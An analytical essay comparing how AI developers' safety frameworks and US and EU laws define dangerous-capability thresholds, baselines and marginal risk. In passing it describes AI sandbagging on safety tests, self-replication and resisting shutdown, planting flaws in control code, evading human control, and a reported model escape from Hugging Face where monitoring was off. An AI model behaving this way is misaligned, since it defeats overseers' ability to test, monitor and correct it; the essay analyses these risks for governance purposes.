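OpenAI measures biological and chemical uplift against a person with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and it gives the same year as an example in the net-new test. It doesn't explain why it chose 2021, but the year before ChatGPT came out is a natural baseline because few people were then using a language model for technical advice. Its High threshold for cybersecurity, however, refers only to "existing bottlenecks", and its thresholds for self-improvement use 2024.

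The main argument for a fixed baseline is that danger can build up through small steps. Suppose a novice in 2021 had one chance in a thousand of completing some attack, and each new model raises that chance by 50%. A developer that worries only if a model doubles the chance compared with the previous model will never worry. Yet after six releases the chance is more than eleven times what it was in 2021. Measured against 2021, it has more than doubled by the second release. A moving baseline also lets a developer use its earlier releases to excuse new ones, since each release becomes part of what attackers already have.

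The case for a moving baseline is that attackers can use whatever tools exist today. If they can already download a model that gives the same help, a company does little to stop them by withholding its own. Kapoor and colleagues use the concept of marginal risk to make this point. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time, because eventually every good model will be far ahead of what was available in 2021 and the comparison will no longer distinguish one release from another.

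The baseline also becomes harder to test against. A control group would need to work without AI, but ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers. Evaluators would also have to exclude other newer tools, or they might credit the model with an improvement that came from better laboratory equipment.

A fixed baseline shows how much danger has accumulated, while a moving one shows how much the next release adds. The fixed baseline seems safer for deciding whether a capability needs guarding at all, because the harm depends on the accumulated total. To decide whether to withhold a particular model, the developer also needs to know what else is available and whether it will stay available. The case for counting open models in a moving baseline is stronger than for closed ones, because a company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

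In rough terms, OpenAI rates a model High if it helps novices enough compared with 2021, even if every competitor sells something equally capable. At the next stage, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers which other companies' models have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards.

### When a competitor releases first

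The framework also has a separate clause on marginal risk. OpenAI recognises that another developer might release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. This could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would make less difference. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only under these conditions:

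- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI presents the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. It stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of whichever competitor prompted the change. If that competitor has almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk has to prevent this, but it has the same weakness as a moving baseline, because several adjustments could each add too little risk to seem meaningful and still add a lot together.

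*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is harsh about the rest of the policy but approves of this clause. The commentator doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitors, but thinks a promise to announce the change and share evidence is better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

### The research categories

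Some capabilities fail the five tests but still worry OpenAI. It calls these research categories, and the 2025 version lists five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test than under real conditions, so that the result misleads evaluators;
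- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown, gathers resources and commits crimes that together cause severe harm, without using any tracked capability;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or planting flaws in the code that is meant to control it;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities, which could help someone create such a threat.

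OpenAI gives two reasons why a capability might be on this list. Either it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it does no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against something else. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately fails a test, is a clear example of the second, because the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs. On Musheno's definition, sandbagging could easily count as significantly dangerous. The actor is the AI system, the constraint is the evaluators' ability to spot a danger, and the change is in concealment.

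A capability's place on the research list has little to do with the size of the harm it could cause. Nuclear weapons pass the severity test, but OpenAI moved them from the tracked list to the research list for two other reasons. Much of the relevant information is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study them in an ordinary setting, and anyone building a nuclear weapon faces large physical barriers.

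Research categories get weaker protection than tracked categories and have no High or Critical thresholds of their own. OpenAI commits to improving the threat models and tests for them, and to publishing summaries "where feasible". For tracked categories, it promises to publish evaluation results for major releases. OpenAI does list some possible responses for research categories. For instance, if a model might be sandbagging, evaluators could assume a cautiously high estimate of its real ability. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it isn't clear whether or when OpenAI will measure these capabilities at all.

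The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looked a lot like long-range autonomy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. It is hard to know whether tracking autonomy would have made a difference, since cybersecurity was already a tracked category and the break-in still happened.

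### Who approves the threat models

The thresholds depend on the threat models. If a threat model wrongly identifies the step that holds attackers back, OpenAI can test that step perfectly and still miss the danger. The people who check the threat models therefore strongly influence what counts as High.

Those people work for OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The group only makes recommendations on releases, and the leadership can decide without it. A committee of the board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

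OpenAI says that academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government contribute to its risk assessments where appropriate, and that it will arrange outside tests of a model when it thinks a release warrants them. But no outsider has to approve a threat model before OpenAI relies on it. There may be good reasons to keep the details from the public, since a precise account of how to cause a catastrophe is itself hazardous. That is a reason to choose reviewers carefully, but it doesn't explain why no reviewer should have a right to object.

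In the earlier version of the framework, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI ignored that commitment, and calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

OpenAI has since allowed more outside scrutiny. In November 2026 it announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will have deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, and will examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work. This could reveal failures that OpenAI's own staff overlook. However, the work ITPro describes doesn't include approving the threat models or setting the thresholds.

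### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that the company thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the accompanying changes, including more monitoring and earlier safeguards during development. These changes affect how OpenAI controls its models, and neither report gives new definitions of High or Critical.

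OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December 2026. It was still using the old thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned that the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. It isn't clear whether this framework is the promised rewrite or a separate document.

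Readers could confuse the Preparedness Framework with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone quoting "OpenAI's definition" should check which document it comes from.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews at three stages: research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to others. At each stage, the company asks whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. A model that can't reach the internet has fewer ways to cause harm, even though its capabilities are the same. The post explains when and how OpenAI manages dangerous models, but doesn't redefine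 what makes them dangerous.

OpenAI made a bigger departure on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number means better prediction.

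Perplexity, like a mathematics score, measures general ability. It doesn't specify an actor, a harmful outcome or a constraint, so a perplexity threshold can't show that a capability is dangerous in Musheno's sense. Such a threshold is closer to the cautious approach of 2023, which may suit a system whose abilities people don't understand.

The other part of the proposal fits the pathway approach better. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Here the actor is the AI system, and the constraint is people's ability to notice and stop what it is doing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If so, general ability could weaken that constraint even in a model with no special skill in biology or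 hacking.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from the company's internal code.

Common thresholds could make the marginal-risk clause less necessary, because a company would have less reason to relax its safeguards if its competitors had to meet the same standard. A News reports that OpenAI made a similar argument, citing the competitive disadvantage of its decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models. But according to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

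## How other developers write their thresholds

AI developers have no common standard for thresholds, so they write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine had capability thresholds, and the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so these are the easiest to compare. Some also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and the four types together are called CBRN. Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. It labels these CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

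| Threshold | Actor | Outcome | Baseline | Word of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and deploying it | Not stated | "significantly" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" |
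| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe harm from a CBRN attack | No generative AI | "material" |
| Meta, High | Small groups with little or moderate skill, or well-resourced skilled groups | The spread of known weapons, or the development of novel biological ones | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | "substantially" |
| Microsoft, Low to Critical | Anyone from a low-skilled person to an expert with a PhD | A known or novel CBRN threat | Publicly available information, mentioned only at Low | "some", "meaningful", "significantly" |

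Google DeepMind's baseline and Microsoft's levels come from the 2025 versions that METR quoted. Both companies have updated their policies since.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that most developers' biosafety thresholds set a level of capability, partly because capability is easier to measure than risk. Meta instead starts from a threat scenario, an account of how someone could cause the harm, and grades a model by how much it would help. The two approaches overlap, because Anthropic's capability thresholds also specify a weapon and the people who would make it.

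### Anthropic: from CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 to CB-1 and CB-2

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it.

Anthropic defines CB-2 by imagining a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This work runs from designing a weapon to deploying it.

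Anthropic's 2025 policy had two earlier thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. As METR quotes it, CBRN-3 had almost the same wording as CB-1, but it included nuclear and radiological weapons and didn't specify how much damage the weapon could do. CBRN-4, which Anthropic (2026) says it added in March 2025, covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The uplift could be a novel design, a much faster process or a dramatic reduction in technical barriers.

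CB-2 covers only novel weapons. A model that halved the time a state needed to produce a known weapon could have reached CBRN-4 but wouldn't reach CB-2. However, CB-2 no longer requires a state programme, so it also covers a private group with enough money and training.

Anthropic reworded CB-2 again on 26 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the previous wording concerned assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the change as a clarification (*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). But the new wording is probably harder to meet, because a model can assist a team a great deal without being able to replace the specialist the team lacks.

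Evaluators can work out what to test from the new wording, because it identifies scarce expertise as the main barrier. In Musheno's terms, Anthropic has written its view of the bottleneck into the threshold. But if teams with good specialists usually fail for some other reason, a model could remove the real bottleneck without reaching CB-2.

CB-2's bar for harm is also very high. COVID-19 killed millions of people, far more than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires.

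The 2025 policy required Anthropic to have safeguards in place for each threshold. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. For CB-1, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

### Google DeepMind: critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* critical capability levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so.

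Suppose a model would need three abilities to rob a bank's customers on a huge scale: finding a flaw in the bank's software, writing code to exploit it, and moving the money without setting off alarms. The minimal set then contains all three, so a model with only two is below the level.

Google DeepMind's approach is close to Musheno's definition because it starts from a pathway. However, the minimal set of abilities a model needs depends on the actor. A thief who can already write the code needs a model with only the other two abilities. Google DeepMind's CBRN level therefore specifies an actor with low to medium resources.

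In version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, a model reached the CBRN level if its uplift to such actors resulted in additional "expected harm at severe scale". "Severe" could describe either the attack or the increase in expected harm. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, which raises expected deaths by ten a year. The model has reached the level on the first reading, because the attack would be severe, but it is far below the level on the second.

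On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, which it said would help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. It announced them in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, tracked levels cover "significant" harm that falls short of severe. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances.

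The tracked and critical CBRN levels are nearly identical apart from the size of the harm. Both apply to models that could enable people with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of an attack. A model can therefore reach the tracked level by fully enabling a much smaller attack, but may reach neither level if it has only half the abilities needed for a catastrophic one. "Significant" describes the size of the harm here, but not in Musheno's definition.

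### Meta: what "uniquely enable" lets through

Meta's original framework based its thresholds on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Read literally, this test permits any model whose help people can get elsewhere. Suppose three companies each build a model that gives novices the same help with an attack. None of the models uniquely enables the attack, because a novice could use either of the others. All three companies could therefore release their models, and novices who previously had no such help would have three sources of it.

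More charitably, Meta may have meant that the attack would be impossible without some frontier model, since the original sentence referred to "frontier AI" in general. All three models would then count. But the thresholds now refer to "the Frontier AI", meaning the particular model under assessment, which makes this reading harder to defend.

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, a model is High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any of the threat scenarios. The three equally helpful models could now all be High, in which case Meta would have to reduce the risk from its own model before releasing it.

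The old phrase "uniquely enable" remains only in one part of the definition of Critical. A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in its planned deployment. If competitors' models offer the same help, Meta's model may therefore stay at High, where the restrictions apply to deployment rather than to further development.

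Meta uses four of OpenAI's five tests, almost unchanged, to choose which outcomes its framework covers, and leaves out "measurable" as a separate test. Its net-new test doesn't count general-purpose AI as an existing tool. Competitors' models therefore don't count when Meta chooses outcomes, but they may count when it decides whether a model is unique.

Meta's words of degree also vary. In the chemical and biological section, a Critical model is one that could "meaningfully", rather than "substantially", contribute before full deployment, and evaluators look for a "material increase" in risk. It isn't clear whether Meta intends these as different standards.

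To assess cyberattack risk, Meta gives a model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta rates it provisionally High until it has tested the model on realistic networks or software. Outsiders can tell what result triggers the further testing, though the 75% doesn't measure how much the model would contribute to a catastrophe.

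### Microsoft: four levels of expertise

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as a document from OpenAI, covers models that could provide "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to develop and deploy a CBRN weapon. METR quotes the four levels from the earlier version:

- **Low:** the model doesn't respond to questions about such attacks, or gives only information that is already public.
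- **Medium:** it gives some assistance to an expert with a PhD-level education who is developing a known threat.
- **High:** it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone of medium skill, such as a person with a science education, working on a known one.
- **Critical:** it gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one.

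For known weapons, the level is higher when the people a model helps are less skilled. This is sensible because far more people lack a PhD than have one, and a model has to supply more expertise to help those without one. Musheno's definition follows the same principle.

Low, however, mixes capability with propensity, because it covers both a model that has no dangerous knowledge and a model that has a lot of it but refuses to discuss it.

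The levels also leave a gap. A model that gives a science graduate more than public information, but not enough to count as "meaningful uplift", is neither Low nor Medium, because its help goes beyond what is public and Medium covers only experts.

### One model under all four policies

If a model lets a science graduate plan a known type of attack as well as an expert could, the graduate still has to get the materials.

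Meta's wording seems most likely to cover this model. One of its scenarios requires only that small groups with low or moderate skill acquire "sufficient scientific capabilities" to succeed at complex chemical or biological work. Meta's original framework required "scientific and operational capabilities", which would have been harder to satisfy with a plan alone. But Meta says it "may" consider barriers such as restricted materials and laboratory access, so its evaluators could still decide that the model doesn't contribute enough to be rated High.

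Microsoft would probably rate the model High, since a science graduate has medium skill and the threat is known. But the model has to increase the person's ability to "develop and deliver" the weapon, and someone with an excellent plan but no materials can't do either.

Anthropic's CB-1 describes the same graduate and raises a similar problem. The person has to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it, but the model only has to help significantly. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a lot of help with planning is enough if the model gives none with materials. CB-1 also applies only if the weapon could do catastrophic damage, so a plan to poison one household wouldn't count. CB-2 wouldn't apply, because the attack is of a known type.

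Google DeepMind's expected-harm wording provides the clearest method. If no graduate could get the materials, the plan adds no expected harm, because one impossible step makes the chance of success zero. If one graduate in a hundred could get them, expected harm rises, perhaps by a lot. Evaluators would therefore need to know how well suppliers and governments control the materials, which they can't learn by testing the model. The size of the attack would then determine whether the model reached the critical level, the tracked level or neither.

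All four policies cover the graduate, and none automatically exempts a model because it can't provide materials. If the materials were easy to get and the attack could kill thousands, the model would probably cross a threshold under every policy. If they were very hard to get, Meta and Microsoft might still rate the model High because of its scientific help, while Google DeepMind's wording suggests that the model would not cross its threshold. None of the policies specifies how much better the plan has to be than one the graduate could have made alone.

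The policies also differ in how they treat a model when a competitor already offers an equally good planner. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI, so the competitor's planner makes no difference. Meta could still rate the model High. Microsoft would have to decide whether answers from a competitor's model are "publicly available" information, and CB-1 has no stated baseline that would answer the question.

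This vagueness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without measurable conditions. The study predates the 2026 rewrites by Anthropic and Meta. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but say it makes companies' decisions hard to predict or check.

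### Ratings that fall as tools improve

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme measures how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than the models and tools already available, so the baseline changes over time. For example, if a jailbreak in 2026 gets a model to write malicious software that no other tool can produce, it would score zero for capability gain in 2028 if free tools could do the same by then. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the draft in the meantime.

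Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic, one of the Forum's founding members, proposed a similar system with a moving baseline in July 2026. For CB-2, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, comparing models with the AI of 2023. The two baselines serve different purposes. A company deciding which jailbreak to fix first can reasonably give a low priority to one that offers attackers nothing new. A company deciding whether a model needs safeguards has more reason to use a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does for biology. Because the jailbreak baseline moves, a falling score isn't evidence that the malicious software has become less harmful.

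Even when a company's threshold has a fixed baseline, the company can in effect use a moving one by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic allows itself this argument, with conditions. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on the argument to go ahead, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds relatively little.

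These conditions let others see when a company uses the argument, but every company could still use it. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure their risk against one another, their standards could weaken together.

### Harms below the bar

All these thresholds focus mainly on very large harms. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, argues that this focus can leave other important risks as "orphans". He compared the safety and compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and concluded that a risk is more likely to remain in a company's own framework if it is severe, measurable and easy to audit, and if addressing it doesn't weaken the company's competitive position too much.

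For example, a model might help stalkers find people who have moved to escape them. Some victims might be killed, but no single case would come close to a catastrophe, and all the cases together might not either. Meta acknowledges that its framework may also leave out catastrophic harms that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, but says other safety processes deal with them. Anthropic likewise refers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

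So someone at the company may well be working on these harms. Maynard accepts this for persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025 and left to its usage policies and misuse investigations. He complains that after that OpenAI had no published thresholds for persuasion and no responses it had committed to in advance, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was doing enough.

It makes sense to keep the bar high for the strictest safeguards because filters that block dangerous biology questions can also block students and doctors. A company that applied such filters to every possible harm would make its models much less useful. A lower tier with lighter safeguards avoids this problem. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are a step toward such a tier, but they cover only two areas.

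Meta also counts some smaller harms as catastrophic. Its list of catastrophic outcomes includes fraud and extortion on a scale that causes "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations". Such scams often develop over weeks or months, so they don't clearly meet Meta's own requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta appears to have judged them too important to leave out.

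Outside pressure can also lead a developer to take responsibility for a risk it had omitted. Maynard notes that harmful manipulation, which overlaps heavily with persuasion, appeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a response to legal requirements in California and the European Union. He found little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime, and attributes its return to regulators' influence over what the company had to report.

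## How laws define the same line

Legislators have less room than companies writing their own policies to use vague terms and leave the interpretation for later, because developers need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models a law covers. They have then defined the harms that developers of those models have to consider.

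### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. After the words "such as by", the order gave three examples:

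- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

The phrase "such as by" joins two different tests. Evaluators can measure a model's performance at a task by testing the model alone, but to find out whether it lowers a barrier for non-experts, they also need to know what non-experts could do without it.

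The first example comes close to Musheno's definition. It specifies an actor (the non-expert) and a constraint (the barrier to entry), but no baseline. Because "such as" introduces examples rather than requirements, a model that made weapons experts much faster without helping novices could still qualify through its performance at dangerous tasks. Read strictly, the order required high performance at a risky task, and a weakened constraint was one sign of the risk.

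A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, because people can easily train safeguards away, as Paul Scharre noted in a 2023 commentary for the Center for a New American Security.

The order required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department was supposed to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A company could therefore count operations instead of working out whether its model lowered anyone's barriers.

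President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A 2026 order created a new category of "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting oversight as voluntary.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, concerns "catastrophic risk". In the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

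- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both the harm and at least one of the three kinds of conduct. If a model could escape its developer's control but had no realistic way to do damage on that scale, the escape wouldn't be a catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the kinds of conduct as four separate items, so a reader could think that any one of them is enough.

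California's threshold is much lower than the one most developers use. A chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet it but fall far short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's framework. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This part of the definition is a judgement about how much harm justifies regulation, since a model's abilities don't change at either number.

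The single-incident rule could exclude harms that build up. Suppose an AI system, acting without supervision, stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year. The losses would total $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts counted as a single incident.

The condition about human oversight excludes more. If a model enables an unskilled criminal to shut down a hospital's computers, it has increased the number of people who can cause that harm, so it is significantly dangerous by Musheno's definition. The 2023 order would probably have covered it too. But if the criminal directs the attack throughout, the attack doesn't fit SB 53's second kind of conduct, even if many patients die. The case is less clear if the criminal types one instruction and walks away, because that may not be "meaningful" oversight.

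For CBRN weapons, the model only has to provide "expert-level" assistance. That term describes the quality of the assistance and doesn't specify who receives it, so how much the recipient needed the help has to be considered under "materially contribute."

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but leaves large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose it. They must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess those thresholds.

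### Can a model make public information dangerous?

SB 53 excludes risk from information that a model outputs if people can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is the closest the definition comes to a baseline, and it resembles NIST's idea of marginal risk. A developer can't claim it by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model.

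The exclusion clearly covers a model that repeats a paragraph from an encyclopedia. It may not cover a model that does something useful with public facts, since the statute doesn't define "substantially similar form".

Suppose a model assembles a plan from 40 scientific papers. The exclusion probably doesn't cover the plan, although it would if a comparable review article were already available. A developer could argue that every fact in the plan is public, but the word "form" suggests that the plan should be compared as a whole. If nobody has published a similar plan, a person without the model would have to find the papers, recognise which parts matter and put them in order, which they may not be able to do.

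Correcting a user's mistakes is even harder to fit within the exclusion. When someone describes a failed experiment and the model identifies the mistake, the general principle may be in any textbook, but the diagnosis depends on what that person did, so no public source contains a substantially similar answer. This kind of troubleshooting is also a natural example of "expert-level assistance", so excluding it would remove much of what the weapons provision seems meant to cover.

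Explanation is the hardest case to classify. A simpler version of a textbook chapter contains the same information, and a court might well consider its form substantially similar. The same applies to a translation, even though it could remove the main obstacle for someone who can't read the original. If the model then answers twenty follow-up questions and adjusts each answer to what the person has misunderstood, the conversation looks more like tutoring than a copy of the chapter.

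The exclusion also applies only to information, so it doesn't cover the risk from a model that acts on public information, for instance by operating laboratory equipment or breaking into a network.

If somebody posts a model's answer on a public website, a court might count the website as "a source other than a foundation model", or it might look at where the text came from. This difficulty is likely to grow, because if the website counts, a model's own outputs could gradually bring its assistance under the exclusion.

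### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), is the same as California's, including the numbers and the exclusion for public information. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* states that the two states require identical frameworks from developers.

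Readers may still come across an older definition from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). As first passed, the act defined "critical harm" as harm to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, Governor Hochul approved it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) repealed the original text and adopted California's definitions.

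The original text was more explicit about cause. The developer's model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Harm inflicted by another person was attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The current definition does not list equivalent conditions.

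Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Before it was signed, the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defined "deploy" slightly differently. In California and New York, giving a model to outsiders primarily for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. The Illinois bill adds research to those purposes, so sharing a model with a university laboratory would more clearly fall outside deployment.

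### Two meanings of "material"

A lawyer reading the phrase "materially contribute" asks whether the developer's model played a real part in causing a particular harm. In an evaluation, a change is "material" if the difference between what people achieve with the model and without it is large enough.

Suppose a trained chemist is making a weapon and asks a model to check a calculation. The model finds an error, the chemist corrects it, and the weapon kills 60 people. A court could find that the model materially contributed, because its answer helped the chemist succeed. But suppose a study had already compared similar chemists and found that 80% completed the work without the model and 81% with it, because most of them would have caught the error themselves. Evaluators would have good reason to call that one-point difference immaterial.

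Conversely, if a model raises the share of students who can design the same weapon from 5% to 50%, evaluators will record a very large change at that step. But if none of the students can get the ingredients, the model contributes to no deaths. Its help also fails the stricter reading of Musheno's "materially", which requires the actor's chance of causing harm to increase.

The chemist's case is debatable even in law. The developer could argue that the chemist would have succeeded anyway, and New York's original "substantial factor" condition would have given that argument a clearer basis. SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute", so it is hard to predict how much weight a court would give the argument. A study that finds little average uplift doesn't prove that a model played no part in a particular attack.

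SB 53 also uses "material" to describe the size of a risk. The risk has to be "material", which presumably excludes remote possibilities, and developers have to treat some deception by a model as a critical safety incident if it demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Anyone applying the statute therefore has to check which noun or verb the word modifies.

### The EU's measurable tiers

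The EU's AI Act, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect may come from a model's reach or from its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the model.

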